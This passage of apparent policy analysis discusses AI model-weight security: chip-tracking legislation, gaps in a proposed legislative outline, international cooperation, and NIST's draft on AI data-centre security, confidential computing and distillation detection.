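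The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly doubted that even location tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Even if Foster's account is right, it shows only that Nvidia could track chips, which is easier than keeping a state from extracting weights.

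The US government had come closer to regulating weight security in January 2025, with its framework for foreign data centres, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the framework. Amodei's outline for new legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has five main elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and rules on the pace of development. Weight binding is not one of them. Legislators could include weight security under risk assessment, but requiring developers to assess a risk leaves them more freedom than requiring them to use particular hardware.

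International cooperation was at an even earlier stage, and no states had implemented the proposals to lock weights jointly. Amodei credits the White House with arranging an AI incident hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation. A hotline can help governments respond when a model is stolen, but it cannot stop the thief from running the model.

#### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In July 2026 NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It examines threats to the computing systems inside AI data centres and suggests defences. It covers model theft, dishonest insiders and conflicts of interest among users, model owners and data-centre operators who may not trust one another.

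Guo and Tomlinson recommend using advances in confidential computing, which they describe as a way to protect data from the data centre's own operators. They do not require developers to encrypt weights for approved chips, specify who should hold the keys or set a test that a product must pass. Companies outside government may use the draft publication voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson also write that AI data-centre security lacks established standards and best practices, and they present the draft as groundwork for future guidelines.

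Guo and Tomlinson also advise operators to detect distillation by logging users' queries and the model's responses, but a confidential service hides both from operators. In Meta's Private Processing, a separate model already checks inside a TEE whether the AI's message summaries meet Meta's rules. A developer could use a similar program to look for distillation, but to detect a campaign spread over many accounts, the program would have to keep and compare some information about users' requests, which a private service is meant to avoid.
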